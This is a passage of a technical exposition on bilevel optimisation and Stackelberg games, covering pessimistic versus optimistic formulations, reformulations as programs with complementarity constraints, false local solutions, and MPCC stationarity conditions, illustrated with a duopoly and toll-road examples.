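Suppose a new toll road saves a driver time worth 2 per trip. The leader sets the toll x to maximise the revenue xy, where y is the fraction of trips the driver makes on the new road. The driver chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise (x − 2)y. If the toll is below 2, the driver always uses the road, and if it is above 2, the driver never does. At exactly 2, every y in this range is a best response, so the leader's revenue could be anything from 0 to 2.

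In the optimistic version, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the best toll is 2, which earns 2. In the pessimistic version, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so a toll of 2 earns nothing. A toll of 1.99 earns 1.99 and a toll of 1.999 earns 1.999, so raising the toll closer to 2 always earns more, and no toll is best. Stein and Zemkoho (2026) explain in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* that pessimistic problems can easily lack a solution in this way, because the leader's worst-case cost can jump up at the point where it would otherwise reach its minimum.

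The KKT form is optimistic because the leader minimises over y as well as x, so ties in the follower's response are broken in the leader's favour. At x = 2 the driver's conditions allow every y between 0 and 1, and the solver picks y = 1. This assumption is reasonable if the leader can break the tie with a tiny discount, as it can here. It is a poor one if the follower is an opponent or the leader cannot break the tie cheaply. The issue does not arise in the duopoly because firm 2 always has a single best response.

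A cautious leader minimises its worst-case cost over the follower's best responses, which *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes as effectively a three-level problem. Stein and Zemkoho reduce it to one level when the follower's problem is convex and the leader's cost is concave in the follower's choice. They replace the inner maximisation with its dual, which is a minimisation, and combine it with the leader's minimisation. The resulting problem has no complementarity conditions and can satisfy LICQ, which an MPCC cannot. If the follower's problem is linear and the leader's cost is quadratic, the resulting problem is an ordinary quadratic program.

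However, the second-order sufficient condition fails at every KKT point of the new problem, so it can never confirm a local solution. Stein and Zemkoho's first numerical results are good and suggest that pessimistic problems may be no harder than optimistic ones. But Aussel and colleagues prove that with several followers, the pessimistic version is harder in the worst case, even when costs and constraints are linear. Their result assumes that two complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe.

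### Three alternatives to the KKT conditions

The ⊥ conditions make an MPCC hard to solve, and there are three common ways to avoid them.

| Approach | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| KKT conditions | A convex follower's problem with a constraint qualification | The ⊥ conditions |
| Differentiating the response | A locally unique response that varies smoothly | Kinks |
| Value function | The follower's lowest possible cost for every x | It rarely has a formula |
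| Strong duality | A linear follower's problem, or a suitable convex one | Products of variables |

**Differentiating the response.** If the follower has a single best response r(x), the leader can minimise F(x, r(x)) over x alone, without a formula for r. The procedure in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) is typical. At the current x, it solves the follower's problem, solves a linear system for the derivative of the response, and uses that derivative to compute the leader's gradient.

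The linear system comes from the implicit function theorem. In the duopoly at q1 = 6, firm 2 has spare capacity, so its condition is q1 + 2q2 − 12 = 0. Differentiating with respect to q1 gives 1 + 2r′ = 0, so firm 2's response has slope r′ = −1/2. Firm 1's profit changes at a rate of 12 − 2q1 − q2 = −3 per unit of its own output and −q1 = −6 per unit of firm 2's output. The total derivative with respect to q1 is −3 + (−6)(−1/2) = 0, as it should be at a local solution.

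At q1 = 4.25, the capacity limit is active, so we differentiate two equations, q1 + 2q2 − 12 + ν = 0 and q2 = 3.5:

- 1 + 2r′ + ν′ = 0
- r′ = 0

Firm 2's output does not change, and its multiplier falls by 1 per unit of q1. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) gives the general version of this system for several followers with equality constraints. The general system has a unique solution if the matrix of derivatives of the followers' KKT conditions is invertible.

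The method fails at q1 = 5 because r′ is 0 on the left and −1/2 on the right. Such kinks are normal when followers have inequality constraints. According to *Optimization Workshop Notes for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs)* (2026), the response is typically only piecewise smooth, and even this requires MFCQ and two further regularity conditions. One remedy is to smooth the follower's problem slightly, as *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* does. Another is to use a bundle method, which combines slopes from several nearby points. *On the role of semismoothness in the implicit programming approach* (Gfrerer, Kočvara and Outrata, 2024) develops the theory for the bundle approach and tests it on problems that include shape design.

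Differentiating the response keeps the leader's problem small, which has made the approach popular in machine learning. However, *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) notes that the second derivatives and matrix inversions require a lot of computation in large games, and proposes a method that uses only first derivatives. Zhu and Boedecker also note that most implementations cannot handle general constraints on the leader that involve the follower's response, such as a cap on the two firms' total output. An MPCC can include such a constraint directly.

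**The value-function constraint.** Let V(x) be the lowest cost the follower can achieve against x. The follower is at a best response exactly when y is permitted and

f(x, y) ≤ V(x).

The difference f(x, y) − V(x) is the most the follower can gain by switching from y, as in the gap function for Nash games. The constraint requires this gain to be zero.

This form needs no convexity, multipliers or constraint qualification for the follower. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) traces it to a 1990 paper by Jiří Outrata and notes that it has the same local and global solutions as the original optimistic problem. It therefore avoids the mismatches between solutions that can affect the KKT form. But evaluating V requires solving the follower's problem to global optimality, and V can have kinks.

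In the duopoly V does have a formula. For q1 between 5 and 12, firm 2's highest profit is (12 − q1)²/4, and the constraint simplifies to

(q2 − 6 + q1/2)² ≤ 0.

The constraint gives the correct response, q2 = 6 − q1/2, but its gradient is zero wherever it holds, and no point satisfies it strictly. The same is true of y² ≤ 0 in Salas's earlier example. Dempe explains in *Transformation of Bilevel Optimization Problems into Single-Level Ones* that MFCQ fails at every permitted point of any value-function problem because the follower's gain can never be negative, so every permitted point minimises it.

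Practical methods therefore approximate V or relax the constraint. *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers* (2026) lists several. These include estimating V with a few gradient steps on the follower's problem, and adding the amount the follower could still gain to the leader's objective as a penalty.

**Strong duality.** A linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose optimal value is the same. For the driver on the toll road, the dual is to find the smallest number μ that is at least as large as each saving on offer, 2 − x from using the road and 0 from avoiding it. The driver is at a best response exactly when some μ satisfies

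- μ ≥ 2 − x and μ ≥ 0
- (2 − x)y ≥ μ

The last line requires the driver's actual saving to reach the bound. If x = 1, μ must be at least 1, so y must be 1. If x = 3, μ must be at least 0, so y must be 0.

In general, a single inequality between the primal and dual objectives replaces all of the follower's complementarity conditions. This inequality is nonlinear because it contains products of the leader's choices with the follower's variables or multipliers, such as xy here. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) uses both this form and the KKT form, and notes that standard linear bounds can replace the products in either form if the variables have known limits.

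For nonlinear followers, two other duals can be used in the same way. Both introduce a second point z at which the derivative of the follower's Lagrangian is zero. With constraints written as g ≤ 0 and multipliers u ≥ 0, the Wolfe form requires f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z) + u · g(x, z). The Mond-Weir form splits this into two conditions, f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z) and u · g(x, z) ≥ 0. Unlike an MPCC, either form can satisfy MFCQ at some feasible points.

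The Wolfe and Mond-Weir forms need different kinds of convexity. *Solving bilevel programs based on lower-level Mond-Weir duality* (Li, Lin and Zhu, 2024) gives an example in which the leader minimises −x − y with x ≤ 1, and the follower minimises y³ + y with y ≥ x. The follower always chooses y = x, so the solution is (1, 1). The Mond-Weir form has this solution, but in the Wolfe form the leader's objective can fall without limit, because y³ + y is not convex for negative y. In the paper's tests on 150 randomly generated problems, the Mond-Weir form was faster than the MPCC and Wolfe forms and more often produced valid solutions. All of these problems were linear, so the tests give little evidence about nonlinear followers, for which the method was developed.

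### Followers known only through their responses

All of these methods need a model of the follower. A road authority may know exactly how much revenue it collects from given traffic but have no formula for how drivers react to tolls. *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (Fischer and Paccagnan, 2026) proposes a method that needs only observations of the followers' response at chosen values of x.

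At each step, the method picks a random direction v of length 1 and observes the response at x, x + sv and x − sv, for a small distance s. It estimates the derivatives of the response from the last two observations,

H = (d/2s) · [r(x + sv) − r(x − sv)]vᵀ,

where d is the number of variables the leader controls. It then combines H with the exact derivatives of the leader's own cost, as in implicit differentiation, and takes a small step downhill.

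The duopoly has only one variable, so H is the ordinary difference quotient. With s = 0.5 at q1 = 6, firm 2 produces 3.25 and 2.75 at the two test points, and the estimate is exactly −1/2. At the kink the outputs are 3.5 and 3.25, so the estimate is −1/4, the average of the slopes on either side.

Earlier query-based methods estimate the derivative of the leader's whole cost from such differences, without using what the leader already knows. Fischer and Paccagnan compared their method with one of these on 225 simulated toll-setting problems and 427 security problems, in which a defender protects up to 300 targets and an attacker responds. Their method did better throughout, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. On the toll problems, it did better with three observations per step than the older method did with eight.

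The convergence proof assumes that the followers have a unique response that changes at a bounded rate, and that the leader's choice is unconstrained. It guarantees a point near which some average of the leader's slopes is almost zero. In the duopoly, q1 = 5 is such a point because firm 1's profit has slope −1.5 on one side and 1 on the other, but firm 1 earns less there than at any nearby output. The simulations also return the exact equilibrium response to every query. Three times per step, a real road authority would have to change its tolls, wait for traffic to settle and measure it with some error.

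## When the one-level problem and the Stackelberg game have different solutions

In the duopoly, the MPCC has the same two local solutions as the Stackelberg game it replaces. In other games, even when the follower's problem is convex, the MPCC can have local solutions that are not local equilibria, and the game's true solution may not be a solution of the MPCC. If the follower's problem is not convex, the global solution of the one-level problem may also fail to solve the game.

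### Which solutions carry over

Dempe and Dutta (2010), in *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program*, found that most earlier work treated the two problems as equivalent, and determined when they are. They study the optimistic version and assume that the follower's problem is convex for every x. A local solution of the game is a local Stackelberg equilibrium in which the follower always chooses a global best response. A solution of the MPCC also includes the follower's multipliers. Let Λ be the set of multiplier vectors μ that satisfy the follower's KKT conditions at (x̄, ȳ).

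| If this is a solution | then so is this | provided Slater's condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| (x̄, ȳ), global, in the game | (x̄, ȳ, μ), global, in the MPCC, for every μ in Λ | at x̄ |
| (x̄, ȳ), local, in the game | (x̄, ȳ, μ), local, in the MPCC, for every μ in Λ | at x̄ |
| (x̄, ȳ, μ), global, in the MPCC, for any one μ | (x̄, ȳ), global, in the game | at every permitted x |
| (x̄, ȳ, μ), local, in the MPCC, for every μ in Λ | (x̄, ȳ), local, in the game | at x̄ |

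The last row causes the most trouble in practice, because a solver returns one multiplier vector and the theorem's condition must hold for all of them. The proof shows why all of them matter. If (x̄, ȳ) is not a local solution of the game, there are better pairs arbitrarily close to it. Slater's condition ensures that each of these pairs has a multiplier vector and that these vectors are bounded, so a subsequence converges to some μ* in Λ. The MPCC therefore has better points arbitrarily close to (x̄, ȳ, μ*), but it may have none close to (x̄, ȳ, μ) for any other μ.

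One multiplier vector is enough for global solutions, because the multipliers do not enter the leader's cost and a global comparison covers all feasible points, however far apart their multipliers are.

In *KKT Reformulation and Necessary Conditions for Optimality in Nonsmooth Bilevel Optimization*, Dempe and Zemkoho study the same relationship when the costs and constraints have kinks.

### How one multiplier vector can block the leader

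Dempe and Dutta illustrate the problem with a follower who chooses the largest y satisfying x + y ≤ 1 and −x + y ≤ 1, which is y = 1 − |x|. The leader minimises (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², and the game's only local solution is (1/2, 1/2).

Let μ1 and μ2 be the multipliers on the two constraints. If x is positive, only the first constraint is active and the multipliers are (1, 0). If x is negative, they are (0, 1). At x = 0 both constraints are active, and any nonnegative μ1 and μ2 that sum to 1 satisfy the KKT conditions.

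The point x = 0, y = 1, μ = (0, 1) is a local minimum of the MPCC. At nearby feasible points, μ2 is still positive, so the second constraint must be active and y = 1 + x. The first constraint then requires x ≤ 0. For these x, the leader's objective is (x − 1)² + x², which is at least 1, its value at x = 0.

In the game, the leader would do better by raising x. At x = 0.1, the follower chooses 0.9 and the leader's cost is 0.82. But the multipliers at x = 0.1 are (1, 0), far from (0, 1), so a local search never compares the two points. The leader can raise x from 0 only if the multipliers there are (1, 0). If both multipliers are positive, both constraints must stay active and x cannot move.

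A search can easily end up at the false solution. If it starts at x = −0.5 and reduces the leader's cost in small steps, it reaches x = 0 with the multipliers (0, 1).

### Two followers

Chaipunya and colleagues extend the local results and the global result to games with several followers. The condition on the multipliers must then hold for every combination of the followers' multiplier vectors.

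In their example, two followers face the constraints above, so each chooses yᵢ = 1 − |x|. The leader minimises (x − 1)² + (y1 − 1)² + (y2 − 1)², which equals (x − 1)² + 2x² for every x and has its only local minimum at x = 1/3. The game's only local solution is therefore (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), where the leader's objective value is 2/3.

At (0, 1, 1) the leader's cost is 1. Whether the MPCC has a local minimum there depends on the multipliers:

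| Multipliers of follower 1 | Multipliers of follower 2 | How x can change | Local minimum of the MPCC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Down only | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Not at all | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Not at all | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Up only | No |

A single follower with a positive second multiplier stops the leader from raising x. With ten followers, each of whose multipliers can be (1, 0) or (0, 1), there are 1,024 combinations, and all but one give a false local minimum.

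Chaipunya and colleagues also consider followers who share a constraint, where each follower's cost depends only on the leader's choice and that follower's own. They propose replacing the followers' game with a single problem, minimising the sum of the followers' costs, and state that the two have the same solutions if the shared constraint is convex. The channel game is a counterexample, because minimising the sum of the two users' costs gives only the variational equilibrium, so a leader who prefers one of the other equilibria would not find it.

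Aussel and Svensson (2019), in *Is Pessimistic Bilevel Programming a Special Case of a Mathematical Program*, ask the same question about pessimistic games. Chaipunya and colleagues say that Aussel and Svensson's results are similar. In the examples above, every follower has a single best response, so ties do not cause the false solutions.

### When the true solution has no multiplier

If Slater's condition fails, the true solution may not satisfy the constraints of the MPCC. In another example from Chaipunya and colleagues, the leader minimises x. Each of two followers chooses a pair of numbers (a, b) to minimise a, subject to

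- a² − b ≤ x
- a² + b ≤ 0

(The paper prints a different cost for the second follower, but the responses it gives match this cost.) Adding the two constraints gives 2a² ≤ x, so x cannot be negative. For x ≥ 0, each follower chooses a = −√(x/2) and b = −x/2. The leader's best choice is x = 0, where both followers can only choose (0, 0).

For positive x, each follower's two multipliers both equal 1/(4√(x/2)). At x = 0 no multipliers exist, because a = 0 there and the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to a, 1 + 2a(μ1 + μ2), equals 1 instead of 0. The true solution, x = 0, is therefore infeasible in the MPCC. Every positive x is feasible and a smaller x is always better, so the MPCC has no solution.

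A solver would produce ever smaller values of x with ever larger multipliers. Each multiplier is 2.5 at x = 0.02 and 250 at x = 0.000002. The choices are then close to the true solution, and the growing multipliers are a useful warning.

In other cases the MPCC gives a wrong solution without warning. The follower in the earlier example, who minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0, always chooses y = 0 but has multipliers only when x = 0. Dempe and Dutta pair this follower with a leader who minimises (x − 1)² + y². The leader's best choice is x = 1, with an objective value of 0. The MPCC permits only x = 0, so its global solution has an objective value of 1 and is not even a local solution of the game.

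### Ruling out false local solutions

The simplest remedy is to make sure that the follower's multipliers are unique. If LICQ holds for the follower at (x̄, ȳ), there is only one multiplier vector to check. In the duopoly, firm 2 cannot both produce nothing and be at capacity, so at most one of its constraints is active and its multipliers are always unique. The MPCC therefore adds no false local solutions there.

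LICQ can fail at the solution for a whole range of similar problems, as Dempe and Dutta show with a slightly larger version of the following example. Take the single follower with y = 1 − |x| again, but let the leader minimise x/2 − y. This cost is 3x/2 − 1 for positive x and −x/2 − 1 for negative x, so the leader chooses x = 0, where the follower's two constraints meet. Small changes to the costs or constraints move the solution slightly, but both constraints remain active there. Dempe explains that LICQ fails roughly only by coincidence if the leader's choice does not affect the follower's constraints, because it then holds at almost all of the follower's feasible points after small changes to the problem.

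If the multipliers are not unique, Slater's condition still makes Λ a bounded set with finitely many vertices, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the examples above. Dempe and Dutta prove that checking the vertices is enough if the constant rank constraint qualification also holds. This condition requires that, for each group of the follower's active constraints, the number of linearly independent gradients is the same at all nearby points. It always holds for constraints that are linear in y with fixed coefficients. Checking the vertices is practical for one follower with a few active constraints, but the number of combinations of vertices can double with each extra follower.

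Without constant rank, the vertices can give the wrong answer. Chaipunya and colleagues adapt an example from Dempe and Dutta in which each of two followers wants to be as close as possible to (0, −1) but must stay inside both discs of radius 1 centred at (x, 1 + x) and (−x, 1 + x). The leader chooses x between 0 and 1/2 and wants the followers to be as high up as possible.

At x = 0 the discs coincide, and the followers choose the lowest point, (0, 0). As x increases, the discs rise and separate, and the lowest point of their overlap moves up, reaching a height of about 0.105 at x = 0.1, so x = 0 is not a local solution of the game. For positive x, symmetry makes each follower's two multipliers equal, and they approach (1/2, 1/2) as x falls to zero. At x = 0 any nonnegative pair that sums to 1 is valid, but the leader can raise x only if both followers have the pair (1/2, 1/2). Giving each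 follower either vertex, (1, 0) or (0, 1), produces a false local minimum. Constant rank fails because the two constraint gradients are identical at x = 0 and independent when x is positive.

Dempe and Mehlitz (2024), in *Duality-based single-level reformulations of bilevel optimization problems*, show that the local result holds under a weaker assumption than Slater's condition. It is enough that nearby best responses have multipliers that can be chosen to stay bounded. One still has to check every multiplier vector at the solution.

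Dempe and Mehlitz trace the false solutions to treating the multipliers as ordinary variables, and find the same problem in formulations based on duality. For the single follower above, the duality constraint is y ≥ 1 + (μ2 − μ1)x. Near μ = (0, 1), a positive x would require y > 1, which the follower's constraints forbid, so x = 0 is again a false local solution. They also prove that MFCQ fails at every feasible point of the Wolfe and Mond-Weir forms, so those forms lack the advantage over an MPCC that Li and colleagues claimed for them.

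A test that takes less computation is to change the leader's choice slightly, solve the follower's problem again and compare the leader's costs. This test doesn't use the multipliers. It can expose a false solution, as trying x = 0.1 does above, but when the leader has many variables it cannot cover every direction, so it cannot prove that a solution is genuine.

### Followers with nonconvex problems

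If the follower's problem is not convex, its local minima, saddle points and local maxima can also satisfy the KKT conditions. The one-level problem lets the leader choose among all of these points, so the leader may choose one that the follower would reject.

The economist James Mirrlees pointed this out in 1975, in a paper published in 1999. The setting was a contract between an employer and a worker. The employer cannot see how hard the worker works, so pay depends on output, and the worker then chooses how much effort to make. Economists often replace the worker's choice by its first-order condition, which they call the first-order approach. Mirrlees's counterexample has no constraints:

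- the leader chooses x to minimise (x − 2)² + (y − 1)²
- the follower chooses y to minimise −x·exp(−(y + 1)²) − exp(−(y − 1)²)

For x near 1, the follower's cost has two local minima, one near y = −1 with a depth of about x and one near y = 1 with a depth of about 1. The follower prefers the one near y = 1 if x < 1 and the one near y = −1 if x > 1, so the leader cannot get the outcome it would like, x = 2 and y = 1. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives x = 1 as the leader's best choice, where the follower is indifferent between the two minima and chooses y = 0.957 in the leader's favour.

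Setting the follower's derivative to zero gives the curve x = e⁴ʸ(1 − y)/(1 + y). The one-level problem minimises the leader's cost along this curve and has three local solutions, none of which is the optimum of the Stackelberg game.

| Point (x, y) | Leader's cost | The follower is at | Local solution of the one-level problem? | Local solution of the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.99, 0.895) | 0.011 | A local minimum | Yes, the best | No |
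| (2.17, 0.41) | 0.37 | A local maximum | Yes | No |
| (1.98, −0.98) | 3.92 | The global minimum | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0.957) | 1.002 | One of two global minima | No | Yes, the best |

The true optimum is not even a stationary point of the one-level problem, so starting a solver there would not help. The curve continues past x = 1, and the leader's cost keeps falling along it.

Whether (1.99, 0.895) is a wrong answer depends on how the follower behaves. The follower is at a strict local minimum there, and the leader cannot gain from a small change in x if the follower stays in the same valley. The point is therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium as defined by Zenati and colleagues, who require only that the follower be at a local minimum. It could be a reasonable prediction for a follower who adjusts gradually, because if the leader raises x slowly from below 1, such a follower stays in the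 valley near 1 until it disappears at x ≈ 2.90.

A follower who searches globally would instead move to y ≈ −0.98, which lowers the follower's cost from −1.04 to −2.01 and raises the leader's from 0.011 to 3.92. The point (2.17, 0.41) is not an equilibrium under either assumption, because the follower would gain by moving in either direction. Requiring the second derivative of the follower's cost to be positive would exclude this point, but not the one at 1.99.

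Bai and colleagues repair the first-order approach by restricting the region where it applies. In Mirrlees's example, they add x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, which leave only points where the follower is at a global minimum. The true optimum then solves the one-level problem. More generally, they look for a direction in which the leader can move without another valley becoming the follower's best. When x falls below 1, for example, the valley near −1 becomes shallower much faster than the one near 1. This characterises a known solution more than it helps find one, because choosing the bound x ≤ 1 requires knowing where the follower switches valleys. For contracts, *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* develops a modified first-order approach that also solves Mirrlees's example correctly.

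### Using the value function instead

The value-function constraint, f(x, y) ≤ V(x), avoids all of these errors because it keeps the optimistic game's local and global solutions, even when the follower's problem is nonconvex.

For the single follower with y = 1 − |x|, the value-function constraint is y ≥ 1 − |x|, so the leader can raise x above zero. In Mirrlees's example, the constraint excludes (1.99, 0.895) because the follower could gain about 0.97 by moving to the other local minimum. *Theoretical and numerical comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and value function reformulations* (2020) uses Dempe and Dutta's examples to show that the value-function form also keeps the true solution where the KKT form has no solution or a wrong one.

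Computing V is still the main difficulty. A grid search is enough for Mirrlees's follower, who has only one variable, but computing V may be infeasible when the follower's problem is nonconvex and has hundreds of variables. In Mirrlees's example, V also has a kink at x = 1, where the solution lies.

Some methods replace the constraint by adding a penalty to the leader's cost, equal to ρ times the follower's possible gain. The penalty gives the exact solution for a finite ρ only under a restrictive condition called partial calmness. Bai and colleagues describe a combined approach that also keeps the follower's first-order conditions, which makes partial calmness more likely to hold. When the leader has a single variable, it holds for almost all problems.

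In Mirrlees's example, raising x along the curve near the true optimum lowers the leader's objective by about 2 per unit and raises the follower's possible gain by about 0.98 per unit. If the first-order condition is kept as a constraint, (1, 0.957) is therefore a local solution of the penalised problem for any ρ above about 2.05. Without that condition, ρ = 3 moves y to about 0.97, and no finite ρ removes the error completely.

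If V takes too long to compute at every step, one can solve the MPCC and compute V once, at the resulting x. In Mirrlees's example, this single calculation shows that the follower could gain 0.97. This check does not detect the false solutions caused by multipliers, because the follower is already at a global best response at those points, and one has to change x to see that the leader can do better.

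## Testing a candidate solution of a program with complementarity constraints

When a solver returns a point for an ordinary optimisation problem, one checks the KKT conditions and then the curvature. For a mathematical program with complementarity constraints (MPCC), the KKT conditions can fail at the optimum. Some of the weaker conditions used instead also hold at points where the leader could improve its objective with a small step.

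Let w be the vector of all the unknowns, and let F(w) be the leader's cost. The complementarity conditions are 0 ≤ Gᵢ(w) ⊥ Hᵢ(w) ≥ 0, where Gᵢ is typically the slack in one of the follower's constraints and Hᵢ is that constraint's multiplier. The problem may also have ordinary constraints, c(w) = 0 and h(w) ≥ 0.

### Why the usual constraint qualifications fail

An ordinary solver needs ordinary constraints, so the usual first step is to replace each complementarity condition by three inequalities:

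G ≥ 0, H ≥ 0 and GH ≤ 0.

These allow the same points, but MFCQ fails at all of them. MFCQ requires a direction that makes every active inequality strict to first order.

- If G = 0 and H > 0, the active inequalities are G ≥ 0 and GH ≤ 0. The direction would have to increase G, but that also increases GH. The same happens with G and H exchanged.
- If G = H = 0, the gradient of GH is zero, so no direction lowers GH to first order.

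LICQ also fails, because it is stronger than MFCQ. Both still fail if we write GH = 0 or add all the products together. Nurkanović, Pozharskiy and Diehl (2023), in *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints arising in nonsmooth optimal control*, see no significant theoretical difference between the common ways of writing the constraints.

One consequence is that the multipliers are unbounded. Take the duopoly's better local solution, (4.25, 3.5), where firm 2 has no spare capacity and ν = 0.75. Let α be the multiplier on the spare capacity, 3.5 − q2 ≥ 0, and let ξ be the multiplier on the product constraint, (3.5 − q2)ν ≤ 0. The KKT conditions require α, ξ ≥ 0 and

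α − 0.75ξ = −4.25.

The pairs (0, 5.67), (4.25, 11.33) and (70.75, 100) all satisfy this, and so do arbitrarily large ones.

Linearised constraints can also contradict each other close to a solution. Leyffer gives the example of minimising x + y subject to y² ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x ⊥ y ≥ 0, which has the solution (0, 1). At the nearby point (0.1, 0.9), the linearised form of y² ≥ 1 requires y to be at least 1.006, but the linearised form of xy ≤ 0, together with x ≥ 0, requires y to be at most 0.9. A method that linearises all the constraints therefore has no feasible step from this point.

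The most serious consequence is that a minimum may have no KKT multipliers at all. Kirches (2023), in the lecture slides *Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints*, uses this problem:

- minimise x₁ + x₂ − x₃
- subject to x₃ ≤ 4x₁, x₃ ≤ 4x₂ and 0 ≤ x₁ ⊥ x₂ ≥ 0

Either x₁ or x₂ is zero, so x₃ cannot be positive and the minimum is at (0, 0, 0). The KKT conditions there would require the multipliers on x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 to be nonnegative and to sum to −2, which is impossible.

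### Stationarity conditions for an MPCC

The remedy is to leave the products out of the Lagrangian and give each side of a complementarity condition its own multiplier:

L = F − λ · c − η · h − Σᵢ (αᵢGᵢ + βᵢHᵢ).

A feasible point is weakly stationary if there are multipliers for which ∇L = 0 and 0 ≤ h ⊥ η ≥ 0, with αᵢ = 0 wherever Gᵢ > 0 and βᵢ = 0 wherever Hᵢ > 0. If Gᵢ = 0 and Hᵢ > 0, then Hᵢ stays positive nearby, so the complementarity condition acts as the equation Gᵢ = 0 and αᵢ can have either sign.

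At a biactive pair, one can leave the point by increasing either G or H, so the signs of α and β matter. *Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (Scheel and Scholtes, 2000) compares several stationarity conditions for MPCCs. The common ones are called B, C and M, after Bouligand, Clarke and Mordukhovich, and S, for "strong".

| Condition | Multipliers on every biactive pair | Implies | Holds at every local minimum under |
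|---|---|---|---|
| S-stationary | α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0 | B and M | MPCC-LICQ |
| B-stationary | No single sign rule | M under MPCC-GCQ, S under MPCC-LICQ | No qualification |
| M-stationary | Both positive, or at least one zero | C | MPCC-GCQ |
| C-stationary | αβ ≥ 0 | Weak | MPCC-GCQ |
| Weakly stationary | Any signs | | MPCC-GCQ |

B-stationarity means that no feasible direction lowers F to first order. If no pair is biactive, the four conditions on multipliers are identical.

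The qualifications in the table are versions of the usual ones that suit complementarity constraints:

- **MPCC-LICQ** and **MPCC-MFCQ** are LICQ and MFCQ for the problem in which both sides of every biactive pair must stay zero, and in every other pair the side that is zero must stay zero.
- **MPCC-ACQ**, named after Abadie, linearises the functions but keeps the ⊥ condition on biactive pairs. It holds if the directions this allows are exactly those in which one can really move.
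- **MPCC-GCQ**, named after Guignard, requires less. Any linear cost that cannot fall along the real directions must also be unable to fall along the linearised ones.

LICQ implies MFCQ, which implies ACQ, which implies GCQ. According to *A new elementary proof for M-stationarity under MPCC-GCQ for mathematical programs* (2020), ACQ and GCQ hold at every feasible point if all the constraint functions are affine, as they are in the duopoly.

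Without a constraint qualification, even C-stationarity can fail at a global minimum. *Piecewise M-Stationarity and Convergence of a Bounding Algorithm for Mathematical Programs* (Wang and Biegler, 2026) gives an example that becomes, after a change of signs, the problem of minimising (u + 1)² + (v − 1)² subject to v² ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ u ⊥ v ≥ 0. The minimum is at (0, 0), where the multipliers on u and v are 2 and −2. As in Salas's example, the failure comes from writing v = 0 as v² ≤ 0.

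Leyffer notes that S-stationarity is equivalent to the KKT conditions of the version with products. At a biactive pair, the product has zero gradient, so its multiplier cannot offset a negative α or β. At other pairs it can, which is why α − 0.75ξ could equal −4.25 in the duopoly. A minimum can therefore lack KKT multipliers only if MPCC-LICQ fails. If MPCC-GCQ holds, a minimum without them must be a biactive point. In Kirches's problem, MPCC-MFCQ holds, but MPCC-LICQ fails because four constraints are active in three dimensions.

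Sources disagree about how often this happens. *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints by disjunctive regularizations* (2026) describes MPCC-LICQ as unrestrictive, because it holds at all feasible points for typical constraint functions. Kirches reports that it is usually considered too restrictive to work with. Changing x₃ ≤ 4x₁ to x₃ ≤ 4x₁ + 0.01 in Kirches's problem shows why both views are reasonable. The solution moves to (0, 0.0025, 0.01), where MPCC-LICQ holds and KKT multipliers exist. But the multiplier on the product is at least 800, and this bound grows without limit as the change shrinks, so a solver could have almost as much trouble with this typical problem as with the exceptional original.

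### The kink in the duopoly

At the duopoly's kink, (5, 3.5), the pair 0 ≤ 3.5 − q2 ⊥ ν ≥ 0 is biactive. Firm 2's output is positive nearby, so we can leave out μ2. Firm 1 minimises the negative of its profit, q1² + q1q2 − 12q1. Let λ be the multiplier on firm 2's first-order condition, q1 + 2q2 − 12 + ν = 0, let α be the multiplier on spare capacity, and let β be the multiplier on ν. Setting the derivatives of L with respect to q1, q2 and ν to zero gives

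- 1.5 − λ = 0
- 5 − 2λ + α = 0
- −λ − β = 0

The solution is λ = 1.5, α = −2 and β = −1.5. The product αβ is 3, so the point is C-stationary. It is neither M-stationary nor S-stationary because both multipliers are negative. Each negative multiplier corresponds to a direction in which firm 1 gains:

- **Cut output.** Firm 2 stays at capacity and ν rises. Firm 1's profit rises by 1.5 for every unit of ν, which is also 1.5 per unit of output cut. At q1 = 4.9 the profit is 17.64, compared with 17.5 at the kink.
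- **Raise output.** Firm 2 cuts its own output and has spare capacity, while ν stays at zero. Firm 1's profit rises by 2 for every unit of spare capacity. At q1 = 5.2, firm 2 produces 3.4 and firm 1 earns 17.68.

The kink is therefore C-stationary even though it is a local minimum of firm 1's profit. This matters because many MPCC methods guarantee only a C-stationary point.

A-stationarity requires at least one multiplier of each biactive pair to be nonnegative. The kink is C-stationary but not A-stationary, so C-stationarity does not imply A-stationarity, although Nurkanović and Leyffer (2025), in *A Globally Convergent Method for Computing B-stationary Points of Mathematical Programs*, list A-stationarity as the weaker of the two.

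M-stationarity excludes this kink, but not every similar point. If firm 2's capacity is k, the kink is at q1 = 12 − 2k, with α = 12 − 4k and β = 3k − 12.

| Capacity k | Kink (q1, q2) | α | β | Strongest condition that holds | How firm 1 can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | (7, 2.5) | 2 | −4.5 | Weak | Cut output |
| 3 | (6, 3) | 0 | −3 | M | Cut output |
| 3.5 | (5, 3.5) | −2 | −1.5 | C | Cut or raise output |
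| 4 | (4, 4) | −4 | 0 | M | Raise output |

If firm 2's capacity is 3, the kink is at (6, 3), which is also the Stackelberg solution without a capacity limit. Firm 1 earns 18 there but could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. The zero multiplier means only that raising output has no first-order effect on its profit.

### Certifying B-stationarity

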